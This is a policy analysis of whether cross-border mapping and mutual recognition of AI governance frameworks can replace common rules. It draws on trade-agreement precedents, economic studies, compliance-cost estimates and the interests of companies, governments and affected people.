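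| HAIP reporting framework | Nothing | Not applicable | No |
| AI clauses in the digital trade agreements above | Nothing specific; governments promise to try to align | The governments | No duty to recognise |

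## Can mapping and mutual recognition replace common rules?

Mutual recognition can replace repeated testing, but experience outside AI suggests it rarely replaces common rules. Governments that accept each other's rules for a wide range of products have also agreed on minimum requirements, excluded some of the riskiest products, or both. Mapping replaces even less, because it doesn't require anyone to accept anything. AI as a whole meets few of the conditions under which recognition has lasted, though some narrow kinds of testing come closer to meeting them.

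### The case for doing without common rules

A treaty with common AI rules would require governments to agree on which harms matter and how much risk to accept. Two governments can start connecting their frameworks without waiting for others. Cernat (2022) argues in *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* that mutual recognition agreements take fewer resources to negotiate and implement than free trade agreements.

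Cernat, a European Commission official writing in a personal capacity, also cites a 2016 survey in which more than 8,000 EU exporters reported over 2,300 problems with testing and certification. More than 90% of these problems were at least partly due to the procedure, as distinct from the technical requirement itself. One Greek maker of frozen yoghurt paid a foreign certifier €60,000 a year because Greece had no accredited body for halal certificates. Recognising more assessors can solve such problems without changing the importing country's requirements.

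Recognizing each other's tests also lets countries keep their own rules. An article on the economics site VoxEU cites the law professor Alan Sykes, who argues that differences in income, culture and attitudes to risk generally justify different rules, even at some extra cost to companies. For instance, a country with few doctors might reasonably accept an AI diagnostic tool that a country with many doctors would reject.

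Common rules can also become outdated. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of INSPIRE, a 2007 EU directive that standardised environmental data. Its drafters had static datasets in mind, so its specifications clashed with live sensor networks and machine learning, and the Netherlands had to build costly software to connect its air quality monitoring systems. A worldwide AI treaty would probably be harder to amend than an EU directive. Two agencies can revise a mapping without asking a legislature, although the mappings between the United States and its partners show that they may not do so.

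The same group makes a fuller argument in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025), a report for CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports international work on AI. They point out that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate AI governance. They doubt that a hierarchy would do better than a network of governments, companies and civil society groups, citing the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared water and fisheries. CEIMIA's accompanying policy brief, which has the same title, recommends more crosswalks, standards that countries can adapt locally, and agreements that make AI audit results portable.

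The comparison with fisheries supports loose networks less than it seems to, because the successful communities in Ostrom's work had shared rules, watched for violations and punished them. CEIMIA also does not propose that recognition fully replace common rules. In its brief, CEIMIA asks governments to convene experts quickly to set common definitions and ways of measuring AI systems, and the report calls for a shared baseline of principles. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the report, and Google would benefit from simpler access to foreign markets, but these recommendations would also require governments to do a good deal of joint work.

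### How recognition can import the weaker rule

The CV-screening program described earlier shortlists women at 87% of the men's rate, which meets Country A's minimum (80%) but not Country B's (90%). If the two countries recognised each other's rules, the firm could sell the program in Country B without improving it. Developers in Country B would then have a reason to demand a lower minimum at home, or to move to Country A.

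Mattoo, an economist who has studied these agreements, describes mutual recognition of standards as, in effect, downward harmonisation, because companies can meet whichever original standard costs them least. A common minimum would limit this effect. If both countries had first agreed on a floor of 85%, Country B would know the worst result it might have to accept, and either country could still require more of its own developers.

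Countries can avoid this problem by recognising only each other's tests. A laboratory in Country A would report the 87% figure, and Country B would refuse the program. But the firm would still face two different limits, so the agreement would only save it a test.

How much the weaker rule matters depends partly on who bears the harm. In *The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements*, Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2021) model companies that adapt products to local tastes, at a cost that rises with the difference between versions. They find that mutual recognition of standards can be efficient in this setting. But when using a product also affects other people in the same country, an efficient agreement has to coordinate the fine details of each government's rules.

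Much of AI falls into the second group. An employer buys the CV-screening program, but applicants suffer if it is biased. A chatbot that helps someone plan a cyberattack may satisfy that user, but the attack harms other people. The economic argument for recognising the rules of the seller's country and letting buyers choose is therefore weaker for these products than for a liqueur.

Recognition also depends on enforcement that the importing government does not control. An inspector from Country B normally cannot enter a developer's office in Country A, so Country B relies on Country A to catch a false report. Faveri and colleagues illustrate the danger with the international telegraph system, which thrived for decades on trust and shared economic interests until Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in the First World War. They conclude that AI arrangements should rely on verification because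 trust can be expected to break down at times.

War is an extreme test, but there are objections to mutual recognition in peacetime too. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of European and American consumer groups, accepted such agreements only under certain conditions. The first was that they improve consumers' well-being, so an agreement that only saved exporters money would not qualify.

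### Five precedents outside AI

Governments have tried recognition with very different amounts of common law and common standards behind it.

| Arrangement | What governments recognised | Common base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU internal market, from 1979 | Each other's product rules | A treaty right to free movement, a common court and, for many products, common essential requirements | Still operating |
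| Australia and New Zealand, from 1998 | Each other's product rules | Close economic and legal ties, with some joint standards | Still operating, with exemptions |
| EU-US agreement, 1998 | Each other's assessors and inspections | International standards for telecoms equipment, much less in other sectors | Two of six sectors working in 2016; medicines revived from 2017 |
| Cybersecurity labels, from 2021 | Singapore's labels and those of Finland and Germany | A European technical standard | Agreements concluded within about two years of Singapore's launch |
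| EU-US data transfers, 2000 and 2016 | American companies' privacy commitments, accepted by the EU | Privacy principles, but no agreed limits on surveillance | The EU's highest court invalidated both |

### The liqueur from Dijon

The EU's principle of mutual recognition comes from a dispute about crème de cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur that contained too little alcohol for German rules. In 1979 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep it out on that ground. Under this principle, a product lawfully made and sold in one member state may enter the others, unless the importing state can justify a restriction, for example to protect health. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) explain in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* that the court asks whether the two states' objectives are equivalent and disregards differences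 in technical detail.

Chen and Mattoo (2004) note in *Regionalism in Standards* that the exception for health and safety substantially weakened the principle, because it allowed a country with strict rules to refuse to treat a laxer country's rules as equivalent. The EU responded by agreeing on common essential requirements for products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, and leaving much of the detail to voluntary standards. By 2004, common rules covered most broad groups of manufactured goods in which technical regulation was important, especially where recognition had been failing.

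The AI Act uses the same combination of common requirements and supporting standards. The EU has stronger courts and institutions for mutual recognition than any other group of countries, yet even the EU chose a single AI law over letting its members write 27 and recognise one another's.

Australia and New Zealand come closer to recognition without common rules. A product that is legal to sell in one country can generally be sold in the other, and the arrangement is based on the assumption that the two countries' objectives are equivalent. Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute this to conditions that few other pairs of countries share, including similar levels of development, compatible regulatory systems and decades of economic integration. New Zealand also takes part in the council that coordinates policy among Australian governments.

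Even so, the two countries exempted road vehicles, medical products, hazardous substances, gas appliances and certain higher-risk foods, though they have since narrowed the exemption for food. They also created a common food safety agency. If close neighbours with similar laws hesitate to recognise each other's rules for gas appliances, governments with less in common have good reason to hesitate to do so for AI systems that can affect someone's job or health.

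### Recognised laboratories and reluctant regulators

The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States was much less ambitious. It allowed approved American laboratories to test products against European requirements before export, and European laboratories to do the same for the American market, but neither side accepted the other's rules. The agreement covered telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines.

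Telecoms equipment was among the easier sectors because its rules increasingly followed international standards. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that the two sides had approved 30 laboratories and other assessors for it by 2016, and that this part of the agreement worked well.

Mutual recognition went badly for electrical safety. The EU allowed manufacturers to declare that their own products met its rules, while OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, required certification by approved laboratories. Fifteen EU countries put forward laboratories, mostly in applications not written in English. OSHA rejected some applications because of their language or because they were incomplete, and insisted on inspecting laboratories itself. The European Commission considered this demand contrary to the agreement, under which OSHA was to rely on European authorities for site visits.

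Medicines were difficult because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to judge each EU country's factory inspection system. It wanted joint training and joint inspections before it would accept a system as equivalent. The three-year transition period ended before this happened, and an extra two years did not make the agreement on medical devices work either.

The agreement's section on recreational boats failed for another reason. It worked from 2000 until 2006, when a revised EU directive added requirements on noise and emissions. The section covered only safety, so it no longer matched the rules companies had to meet. By 2016 only the sections on telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility were operating, and they covered about a fifth of the trade the whole agreement was supposed to cover.

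In 2004 the EU and the United States concluded a separate agreement on marine equipment with relatively little trouble, because both already followed the International Maritime Organization's rules. It covered 49 types of equipment and let products approved on one side be sold on the other without another test. The same two partners had failed to agree on electrical safety, so the common rules probably explain much of the difference in outcome.

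The Commission drew that conclusion the same year, saying it was "not worth pursuing new negotiations" on recognition where the two sides had not aligned their requirements. It also observed that a political agreement cannot guarantee results when an independent agency has to carry it out. Ministers who announce that AI regimes are interoperable face the same problem if the regulators concerned have not agreed.

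The medicines section later recovered. A 2012 American law allowed the FDA to rely on suitable foreign inspections, the two sides observed each other's inspectorates, and a revised text took effect in November 2017. By July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU. Regulators can therefore build trust after a failure, but here it took 21 years from the original agreement.

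### Labels with levels

Singapore's cybersecurity labels show how quickly countries can agree on mutual recognition when a common standard already exists. Singapore launched the labels for smart home devices in October 2020 and agreed on mutual recognition with Finland a year later and with Germany in October 2022. All three countries drew on EN 303 645, a European standard that sets basic security requirements for connected consumer products, such as not giving every unit the same default password.

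The labels did not have to be equally demanding. Singapore's scheme has four levels and requires laboratory testing from Level 3 up. It treats a Finnish label as equal to Level 3 and a German one, which relies mainly on the manufacturer's declaration, as equal to Level 2. In return, Finland accepts Singaporean products at Level 3 or above, and Germany accepts those at Level 2 or above within the categories the agreement covers. A company with a German label can therefore get Singapore's Level 2 without repeating the work, but needs more evidence for Level 3.

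Governments could copy this design for AI. A regulator could treat a completed AI Verify self-assessment as equal to the lowest level of its own scheme and require independent tests for higher levels.

However, the agreements cover a fairly easy case. Checking whether a camera has a shared default password is much simpler than checking whether a hiring tool is fair, and most products can be sold without a label. A recognised voluntary label will not by itself satisfy the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a binding law on connected products that applies in full from December 2027. A Singaporean manufacturer whose label Germany recognises could still have to complete the EU's own procedure.

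### Two data agreements that failed in court

The EU generally allows companies to send personal data to another country if that country protects the data adequately. Under the Safe Harbour arrangement of 2000, the European Commission treated American companies as providing adequate protection if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. This was one-sided equivalence, since the Commission decided for the EU alone.

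American national security requirements took precedence over the privacy principles. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook's data transfers to the United States. In October 2015 the Court of Justice invalidated the Commission's decision. Protection abroad had to be "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, and the Commission had not shown that American law met this standard.

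The replacement, Privacy Shield, added written assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson to handle complaints from Europeans. In July 2020 the court invalidated the Privacy Shield decision too. It found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not issue binding orders to the intelligence services. Thousands of companies lost their legal basis for data transfers without a grace period.

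Both arrangements had a common text, so a mapping between the privacy principles and European law would have found many matches. They failed because the American government could override the companies' promises and Europeans had no effective remedy. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if a developer's published safety framework looked adequate but national law let the government override it, or if people harmed abroad could not bring a complaint.

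A third arrangement followed in 2023, after the United States had limited surveillance further and created a special review court. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed. Even in this example, recognition has depended on the United States bringing its rules closer to the EU's.

### What the trade studies measured

Economists have tried to measure whether recognition or harmonisation does more for trade. Chen and Mattoo examined manufacturing trade among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. They recorded every harmonisation directive and recognition agreement between them, matched each to the industries it covered and estimated how trade changed afterwards. Their model controlled for yearly conditions in each country's industries and for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance.

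The results below depend heavily on whether a recognition agreement had restrictive rules of origin, which limit its benefits to products made in the participating countries. Under such rules, a Brazilian product tested in Australia would still need another assessment in the EU.

| Type of agreement | Trade between members | Exports to members from countries left outside |
|---|---|---|
| One harmonisation directive | Up 32% | Up 34% from developed countries, down 16% from developing ones |
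| Recognition without restrictive rules of origin | Up about 89% | More than doubled, with developing countries gaining most |
| Recognition with restrictive rules of origin | Up more than tenfold, from a trivial starting level | Down 28% from developed countries, down 39% from developing ones |

Chen and Mattoo suggest that developing countries lose from harmonisation because stricter standards cost their companies more and they benefit less from a larger market. Mattoo gives the example of EU limits on aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, in food. When the EU harmonised these limits in the late 1990s, several members tightened their rules sharply. Another study estimated that African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe may have fallen by as much as $670 million as a result.

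The table's apparent ranking of recognition above harmonisation is fragile. When Chen and Mattoo controlled for changes in the general relationship between each pair of countries, the effect of recognition without restrictive origin rules fell to about 38%, while that of a harmonisation directive rose to about 58%. The two figures also measure different things, because an industry could have several directives but the model counted only whether a recognition agreement existed. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. In the more cautious abstract of the published version, *Regionalism in standards*, Chen and Mattoo (2008) conclude that harmonisation "may" reduce the exports of excluded countries, especially to markets that have made their standards stricter.

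Baller's *Trade effects of regional standards liberalization* (2007) separated whether companies start exporting from how much they export. Recognition of testing strongly increased both for participating countries. Harmonisation did almost nothing for its members but greatly helped developed countries outside the agreement, while developing countries outside it did not seem to benefit. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the study covered only telecoms equipment and medical devices, and companies that already exported telecoms equipment gained little or nothing from recognition.

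Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012) help explain the mixed results in a later study of regional trade agreements. They found that recognition increased trade more than harmonisation did, and attributed this to the recognition of testing and certification. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that, in the same research, harmonisation had the larger effect when the agreement concerned the standards or regulations themselves. This suggests that governments can use recognition to avoid duplicate tests and harmonisation to make products more alike.

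Cernat includes Prayer's estimates from 2021. Across these and the two earlier studies, the estimated increase is 15 to 40% in the value of exports and up to 50% in the probability of exporting new products or entering new markets. These are large gains for the products concerned, but companies may gain much less relative to the whole cost of selling abroad.

Correia de Brito and colleagues cite estimates that regulatory and other non-tariff barriers added 21.5% to the cost of American goods exported to the EU and 25.4% in the other direction. They think repeated testing accounted for only a few percentage points of this, and differences in the rules for most of the rest. In telecoms, where the recognition agreement worked, the barriers still added about 19% and 23%, respectively.

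All of these studies concern physical goods. The closest figure for digital trade comes from a 2023 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation study, cited by Faveri and colleagues, which found that effective digital trade rules raised trade in digitally ordered or delivered products by 11 to 44% in successive years. Those rules cover far more than recognition, so the figure is weak evidence of what an AI agreement would achieve. An AI developer can also deliver its product without shipping samples or waiting at a border, which removes some of the expense and delay that made recognition valuable for goods.

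### Does AI meet the conditions?

The precedents suggest that recognition lasts only if the two sides offer comparable protection, have competent assessors, keep sharing information, and each have a way to withdraw. Comparable protection matters less if they recognise only each other's tests.

AI rules are furthest from meeting the first condition. The EU's code of practice and California's law are better candidates for mutual recognition than most, but both let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. If the EU and California recognised each other's rules, they would largely be accepting individual companies' judgement, and neither could be sure how much protection it was getting.

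Common minimum rules would help most where an unsafe system can harm people other than its buyer. For a few serious risks, governments could agree on what a developer must test, who must see the results and which results should stop a release, and leave the rest to national law. These rules need not be as detailed as the AI Act.

Competent auditors of AI management systems are easier to find than competent testers of AI agents, because only the auditors have a common standard so far. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) warns that certification schemes for AI are multiplying without recognition agreements between them. Each new scheme gives foreign regulators another set of auditors to evaluate.

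Accreditation could make that task easier. The trade agreement between the EU and Canada relies on laboratories' accreditation to common international standards, which avoids the slow government approvals of the 1998 agreement. A country can also act alone. Japan has approved foreign assessors for certain products without asking for anything in return, to save the cost of negotiating and maintaining an agreement. By 2016, however, it had approved only seven. An AI regulator could similarly begin by approving one or two foreign laboratories it knows well.

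The third condition, information sharing, has to cover rule changes as well as product failures. The section on recreational boats stopped working because one side added requirements that the agreement did not cover, and AI rules are changing much faster than boat rules did. Regulators would also have to share incident reports, which they have no general duty to do now.

A telephone maker needs time to redesign and manufacture its product, but an AI company can change a chatbot's underlying model or safety filters overnight. A recognition agreement would therefore have to specify which changes a company must report and which require another test.

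A right to withdraw is the easiest condition for governments to write into an agreement. The 1998 text let either side challenge a single laboratory, suspend its obligations or end the agreement, which is better than having to choose between full recognition and none. Governments could add a transition period, with an exception for urgent dangers, so that companies would not suddenly lose their right to sell, as many lost their basis for data transfers in 2020.

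Withdrawal works less well for models that anyone can download. If a foreign test missed a serious danger in a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, a regulator can order the developer to block access. But once people have copied a model's weights, no regulator can recall every copy. Governments should therefore be slower to rely on foreign approval for releasing such models, particularly when the possible harm is severe.

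Singapore and the EU could more easily start with a test of whether hosted chatbots follow instructions hidden in documents. They could agree on the method, accredit a few laboratories, tie every result to a particular version of the product and each set their own pass mark. The Singaporean firm could then use one report in both markets until it changed the chatbot significantly.

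## Who gains when regimes are declared interoperable?

Governments gain most easily from declaring their AI regimes interoperable, because they can get prestige and diplomatic contact without changing any laws. Companies can save some searching and redrafting, but larger savings come only when a regulator accepts work done abroad. People affected by AI systems gain no new rights from a declaration, and some kinds of legal recognition could weaken their existing protections.

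| Group | What a declaration can bring | What needs legal recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational developers | A voice in setting the agenda | One report or test that counts in several markets |
| Small exporters | A free guide to overlapping provisions | Fewer paid assessments |
| Governments whose framework others map to | Influence over vocabulary | Compliance with their framework counting abroad |
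| Small trading states | Standing and access to larger governments | Easier market entry for their companies |
| Auditors and certifiers | Demand for advice | Certificates that count in more places, though with fewer repeat audits |
| People affected by AI systems | Nothing directly | Remedies across borders, or weaker rules from abroad |
| Countries absent from the talks | Free documents | Benefits only if the agreement is open to outsiders |

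### The companies in the room

Singapore and the United States held a business roundtable alongside their October 2023 announcement. MDDI lists seven participants from Singapore (the AI Verify Foundation, AvePoint, CorgiAI, Grab, Nium, Resaro.ai and ST Engineering) and six from the United States (Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Splunk). Two of the participants had a particular interest in testing. The AI Verify Foundation promotes the framework the governments had just mapped, and Resaro sells independent tests of AI systems.

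According to the ministry, the participants agreed that international cooperation should reduce fragmentation and be inclusive and representative. They welcomed the prospect of joint regulatory sandboxes, international standards and secure data flows. The ministry's list includes no consumer group or trade union. The ministry's summary mentions no request that either government accept the other's assessments, but it records only points of agreement, so some companies may have wanted more.

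Two years later OpenAI asked for much more. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), urged California's governor to consider developers of advanced models compliant with state requirements if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with the US testing centre, so it could have qualified by either route.

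Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies have the sensitive information and national security expertise that some tests require, and a state does not. But California's law now requires companies to publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, which a voluntary testing agreement does not necessarily do. Californians could have gone without those requirements in exchange for tests whose results they might never see. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the proposal regulatory arbitrage presented as harmonisation.

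California's law, signed the next month, granted little of the request because it recognises only federal standards on incident reporting. An Illinois bill later included both of OpenAI's routes, but the state passed a different law.

OpenAI has since made some of this saving on its own. In May 2026, CIO Dive reported, it released a single governance framework that responded to both California's law and the European code. This is feasible because the rules for advanced models overlap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that they generally call for developers to assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and publish a safety protocol, though they differ more in what they govern. A company with enough lawyers can work out the overlap without an official mapping.

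Large companies may even benefit from fragmentation, since it burdens their smaller rivals more. Faveri and colleagues give the example of mobile phones in the 1990s, when two incompatible network standards divided the market. Qualcomm, Nokia and Verizon thrived, while small handset makers could not afford to support both. In a post about Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) similarly said that large firms can absorb regulatory costs that early-stage teams often cannot. It also asked California to exempt small developers, which is some evidence that it did not want relief only for itself.

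### What it costs to follow several regimes

Few estimates exist of the cost of following several AI regimes at once, and most come from interested parties. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026) includes one, based on data from five Canadian federal bodies, five provincial public bodies and five private companies. Etemad works for Scitus Solutions, which shares its name with the proposed framework.

Organisations that dealt with each Canadian jurisdiction separately needed 12 to 16 weeks per AI system. They produced three to five sets of documents that shared 60 to 70% of their content, and still missed 15% of the requirements on average. Those without enough in-house expertise paid $45,000 to $75,000 per system for outside help.

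Etemad multiplied three or four weeks per jurisdiction by an average of four jurisdictions, which gives 12 to 16 weeks, and puts the total at 192 to 256 hours. That is about two working days a week for one person, so the number of weeks overstates the workload.

The savings are less certain than the costs. Etemad estimates that a combined assessment would take a hospital six weeks instead of 16, and a company in Quebec with a hiring tool four weeks instead of ten. Both organisations are hypothetical, and Etemad acknowledges that the framework has not been validated in real use. Canada is also a favourable case, because Etemad found 23 overlapping requirements and only two potential conflicts. A company that has to follow Canadian, Chinese and European rules would probably have fewer overlapping requirements to combine.

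Estimates of the cost of complying with even a single regime vary widely. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites €7,500 and up to two and a half days for an assessment under the EU's AI Act, while *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both also cite an estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost. The €7,500, the two and a half days and the 17% all date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final Act. None of these figures measures how much a company would save if another country accepted its EU compliance documents.

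The trade association ACT | The App Association produced a much larger figure from surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms. It calculated that delays to AI models and product launches cost firms in the EU and UK $109,000 to $375,000 a year on average. Most of this is money that firms would supposedly have saved by using AI sooner.

The association estimated those savings by multiplying typical operating costs of $1.75 million a year by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%), the share of savings that depend on the delayed models (assumed to be 50%) and the share of those savings that firms cannot recover through workarounds (assumed to be 70%). This gives about 18% of operating costs, or $313,000 for a one-year delay.

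The formula omits the size of the savings. Firms in the same survey reported that AI reduced their costs by a median of 8.9%. Including that figure would cut the estimate from $313,000 to about $28,000. The estimate also concerns delay under European and British rules, including competition and data protection law, so it is poor evidence of what duplicate AI assessments cost.

Mapping AI risk frameworks would leave many of these other costs in place. IMD, a business school, notes that a company selling AI products across Asia must also follow China's data rules, India's consumer protection law and Australia's online safety rules.

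### Small exporters and fixed costs

Small exporters have the strongest economic case for legal recognition, because the cost of an assessment does not fall in proportion to a company's sales. Etemad's figure of $45,000 to $75,000 would be about 2 to 3.5% of the $2.15 million that the typical firm in the App Association's surveys earns in annual revenue. This percentage is rough because the figures come from different countries, but the same cost would be a negligible share of a multinational's revenue.

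A World Trade Organization study found that fragmented AI rules may particularly affect trade by small firms, Zawya reports. According to Digital Watch's *OECD warns on cybersecurity regulation fragmentation*, the OECD has given a similar warning about cybersecurity rules and added that compliance may divert resources from security.

Common rules do not necessarily remove the disadvantage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews research on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One study found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that companies stored 26% less data, but their total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6%. According to the review, the robust finding is that small firms bore the costs and large firms benefited from the resulting market concentration.

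The GDPR already applies across the whole EU, so these small firms suffered under a largely harmonised law. They would have suffered more under 27 different laws, but even one takes time to read and apply. India's data protection act deals with this more directly by reserving the heaviest duties for the largest processors of data. Governments could therefore help small exporters as much by reducing duties for low-risk products as by mapping duties between frameworks.

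Shared standards can also create new barriers. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) support common technical standards for AI but warn that large companies can capture them, tie them to their own software or make them too expensive for others to follow. They want open standards, free working examples and public help with implementation. A firm the size of the Singaporean developer in the earlier examples might benefit more from software that filled in the American file from its AI Verify results than from a 212-row table.

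### Writing the terms that others use

A government gains influence when others map their frameworks to its own, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone to change a law. NIST's public list of mappings, which had 12 rows in June 2026, gives a rough idea of how much of this mapping has been done.

| Provider | Rows | What the provider mapped to NIST's work |
|---|---|---|
| INCITS, an American standards committee | 3 | ISO/IEC 23894, 42005, 5338 and 5339 |
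| NIST | 3 | AI Verify; a draft of ISO/IEC 23894; a group of OECD, EU and US texts |
| Singapore's IMDA | 1 | The updated AI Verify |
| TTA, a Korean telecoms standards body | 1 | Its guidebook on trustworthy AI |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 1 | AI Guidelines for Business, in two documents |
| University of California, Berkeley | 1 | A taxonomy of trustworthiness |
| Microsoft | 1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
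| BSA, a software trade association | 1 | Its own framework |

American organisations provided nine of the 12 rows. Five rows concern international standards, and four concern frameworks from Singapore, South Korea and Japan. The EU's AI Act appears only in a comparison from January 2023, when it was still a proposal. No row concerns a national framework from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or China.

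The count needs some caution because NIST lists only mappings that involve its own framework, so that framework appears in every row. A similar list kept in Brussels or Beijing would centre on a different framework. The rows do show that three Asian governments or standards bodies thought it worthwhile to explain their guidance in terms of the American framework.

A Korean official who prepares such a mapping has to sort Korean provisions under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Korean companies then learn these categories, which American companies already know. The United States can also change the terms alone, as it is doing in the current revision. But its partners can still ignore NIST, which has no authority over them and cannot penalise their companies.

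The EU has much more power to compel compliance. A foreign company that wants to sell a high-risk system there must comply with the AI Act, whether or not its own government has agreed to anything. Wasi and colleagues put the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Faveri and colleagues see the Act's reach across borders as a problem for companies outside the EU, which face higher compliance costs.

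European rules can also spread through companies that have already accepted them. OpenAI decided to sign the EU's code and then asked an American state to treat signing it as sufficient compliance. Any company in that position has a reason to recommend European rules elsewhere, because it has already paid the cost of following them. The EU therefore needs mappings less than the United States does, and it would lose some leverage by accepting foreign rules.

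Public purchasing could give voluntary terms more force. Wasi and colleagues describe how the US government made the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, a practical requirement for suppliers. It used an executive order and purchasing rules, without a treaty. If federal agencies asked for AI documentation organised by NIST's functions, foreign suppliers would have to provide it, which would make the existing mappings more valuable to them.

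### What a small trading state receives

Singapore's immediate gains in 2023 were diplomatic. Two of its ministers led a meeting in Washington with the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and its companies took part alongside Amazon and Google. In May 2024, Singapore joined the EU and nine more populous countries in signing the Seoul Declaration, which Tech Policy Press describes as a commitment to cooperation and interoperable AI governance.

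This standing has practical uses. A government that helps write a mapping can make sure its own framework is included, and a developer choosing where to base itself in Asia may prefer a country whose guidance American customers can follow. Neither benefit requires American regulators to accept AI Verify.

A small state is in a weaker position when it seeks legal recognition because it has less to offer in return. The EU would gain easier access to about six million people in Singapore, while Singaporean firms would gain easier access to about 450 million in the EU. Singapore can still obtain recognition in easier cases, as it has for its cybersecurity labels.

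### Auditors and advisers

Auditors can earn money from interoperability even when no regulator takes part. Bitsight, which sells security products, points out in *Mapping Security Controls to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can certify compliance with NIST's framework, and presents ISO/IEC 42001 as the certifiable counterpart. A company with an ISO certificate could attach Microsoft's mapping and offer both to an American customer as evidence that it follows NIST. If customers accept this evidence, demand for certificates will grow.

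Some proposals would give certifiers a larger role. The roadmap by Faveri and colleagues would make certification and assurance the "unifying layer" between AI regimes. One of its four authors was head of AI policy at Armilla AI, which assesses and insures AI systems, although the roadmap declares no conflicts of interest. The proposal may still be sound, since governments cannot rely on companies' claims unless an independent body checks them.

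Under full mutual recognition, an international certifier could sell one audit for several markets and win customers from local competitors. A local certifier could lose clients who currently need a second audit to enter its country. Consultants might also lose income, because what Etemad's organisations paid for outside expertise depended partly on how complicated the rules were.

### A rejected job applicant

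Suppose the Singaporean firm's program wrongly rejected one woman in September 2023 and another a month after the governments declared their frameworks interoperable. The second woman would have the same rights as the first and could complain to the same authorities. No inspector would have gained any power to examine the program.

Legislation can give applicants rights over automated decisions. According to Etemad, Quebec's Law 25 requires organisations to tell people when a decision about them is automated and to explain the factors behind it on request. People can also ask for a review by someone with authority to overturn the decision. Etemad maps this law to NIST's framework, but the mapping does not give an applicant in Singapore a right to a review.

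Faveri and colleagues want interoperability standards to let people understand, contest and seek redress for harmful AI decisions regardless of borders. The applicant would benefit from this only if a regulator or court accepted her complaint and could enforce its decision against a foreign company. The OECD's National Contact Points can hear such complaints but can only mediate and make recommendations.

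An applicant could also benefit indirectly. If a mapping leads the firm to a bias test it had overlooked, the next version of the program may treat women more fairly. Mutual recognition, however, could leave her relying on weaker foreign rules.

The cost estimates above omit what the applicant gains from the spending. The OECD observes that businesses may focus on reducing costs and disruption, while consumers and civil society groups may prioritize protection and transparency. Having to explain a rejection costs a company money, but the explanation may be the applicant's only way to discover a mistake.

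Civil society groups raised this imbalance in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the day after the UN's Global Dialogue ended. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) summarises a meeting of 180 people, including 70 from civil society and 17 from industry. Participants concluded that affected communities had the least influence over AI systems and that remedies remained largely fragmented. They also said that international forums had not been open about how public contributions shaped the outcome. OECD Watch had similar concerns about how the OECD's guide for companies treats remedy.

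### Countries outside the talks

Countries that do not take part may end up using terms that suit other countries' risks. Howell and Ifayemi warn against letting a small group of nations from the Global North set the agenda for interoperability. No country from Africa, Latin America or South Asia signed the Seoul Declaration.

Participants at the Geneva meeting said that users can get around models' safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data, a danger that many standard tests do not measure. Two wealthy countries could align their testing rules perfectly and still fail to test for this danger. The participants also worried about dependence on companies and institutions in the Global North for computing power and safety expertise.

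Absent countries can still read the published mappings for free and suggest new ones. NIST accepts suggestions by email if a mapping describes its framework accurately, connects it to a free resource and does not advertise a product. A Kenyan ministry could submit one without negotiating with the US government. But it would need staff to write and maintain the mapping, and participants in Geneva called financing the largest and least discussed part of the AI divide.

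Legal recognition carries higher stakes for outsiders, who gained from some agreements on goods and lost from others. A Kenyan developer would fare better under an AI agreement that accepted any competent laboratory's report than under one that covered only its members' products. Countries could also negotiate as a group. African ministers adopted a continental AI strategy in June 2024, and a common African framework would offer foreign governments a larger market in return for recognition.

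### Does interoperability delay binding rules?

Critics worry that declarations of interoperability make binding rules seem less urgent. A government can announce progress without legislating, and companies can argue that they already follow a framework that officials have endorsed. OpenAI took the argument further in its letter, from saying that two regimes are similar to asking that signing one satisfy the other.

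So far there is little evidence that mappings have prevented legislation. South Korea's parliament passed the binding AI Basic Act three days after the date on the Korean mapping. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on advanced models since 2025. Singapore still relies mainly on voluntary guidance for AI in general, but it already did so before 2023. Companies can also weaken laws more directly. Faveri and colleagues cite research on Brazil, where large technology companies weakened a bill's accountability provisions.

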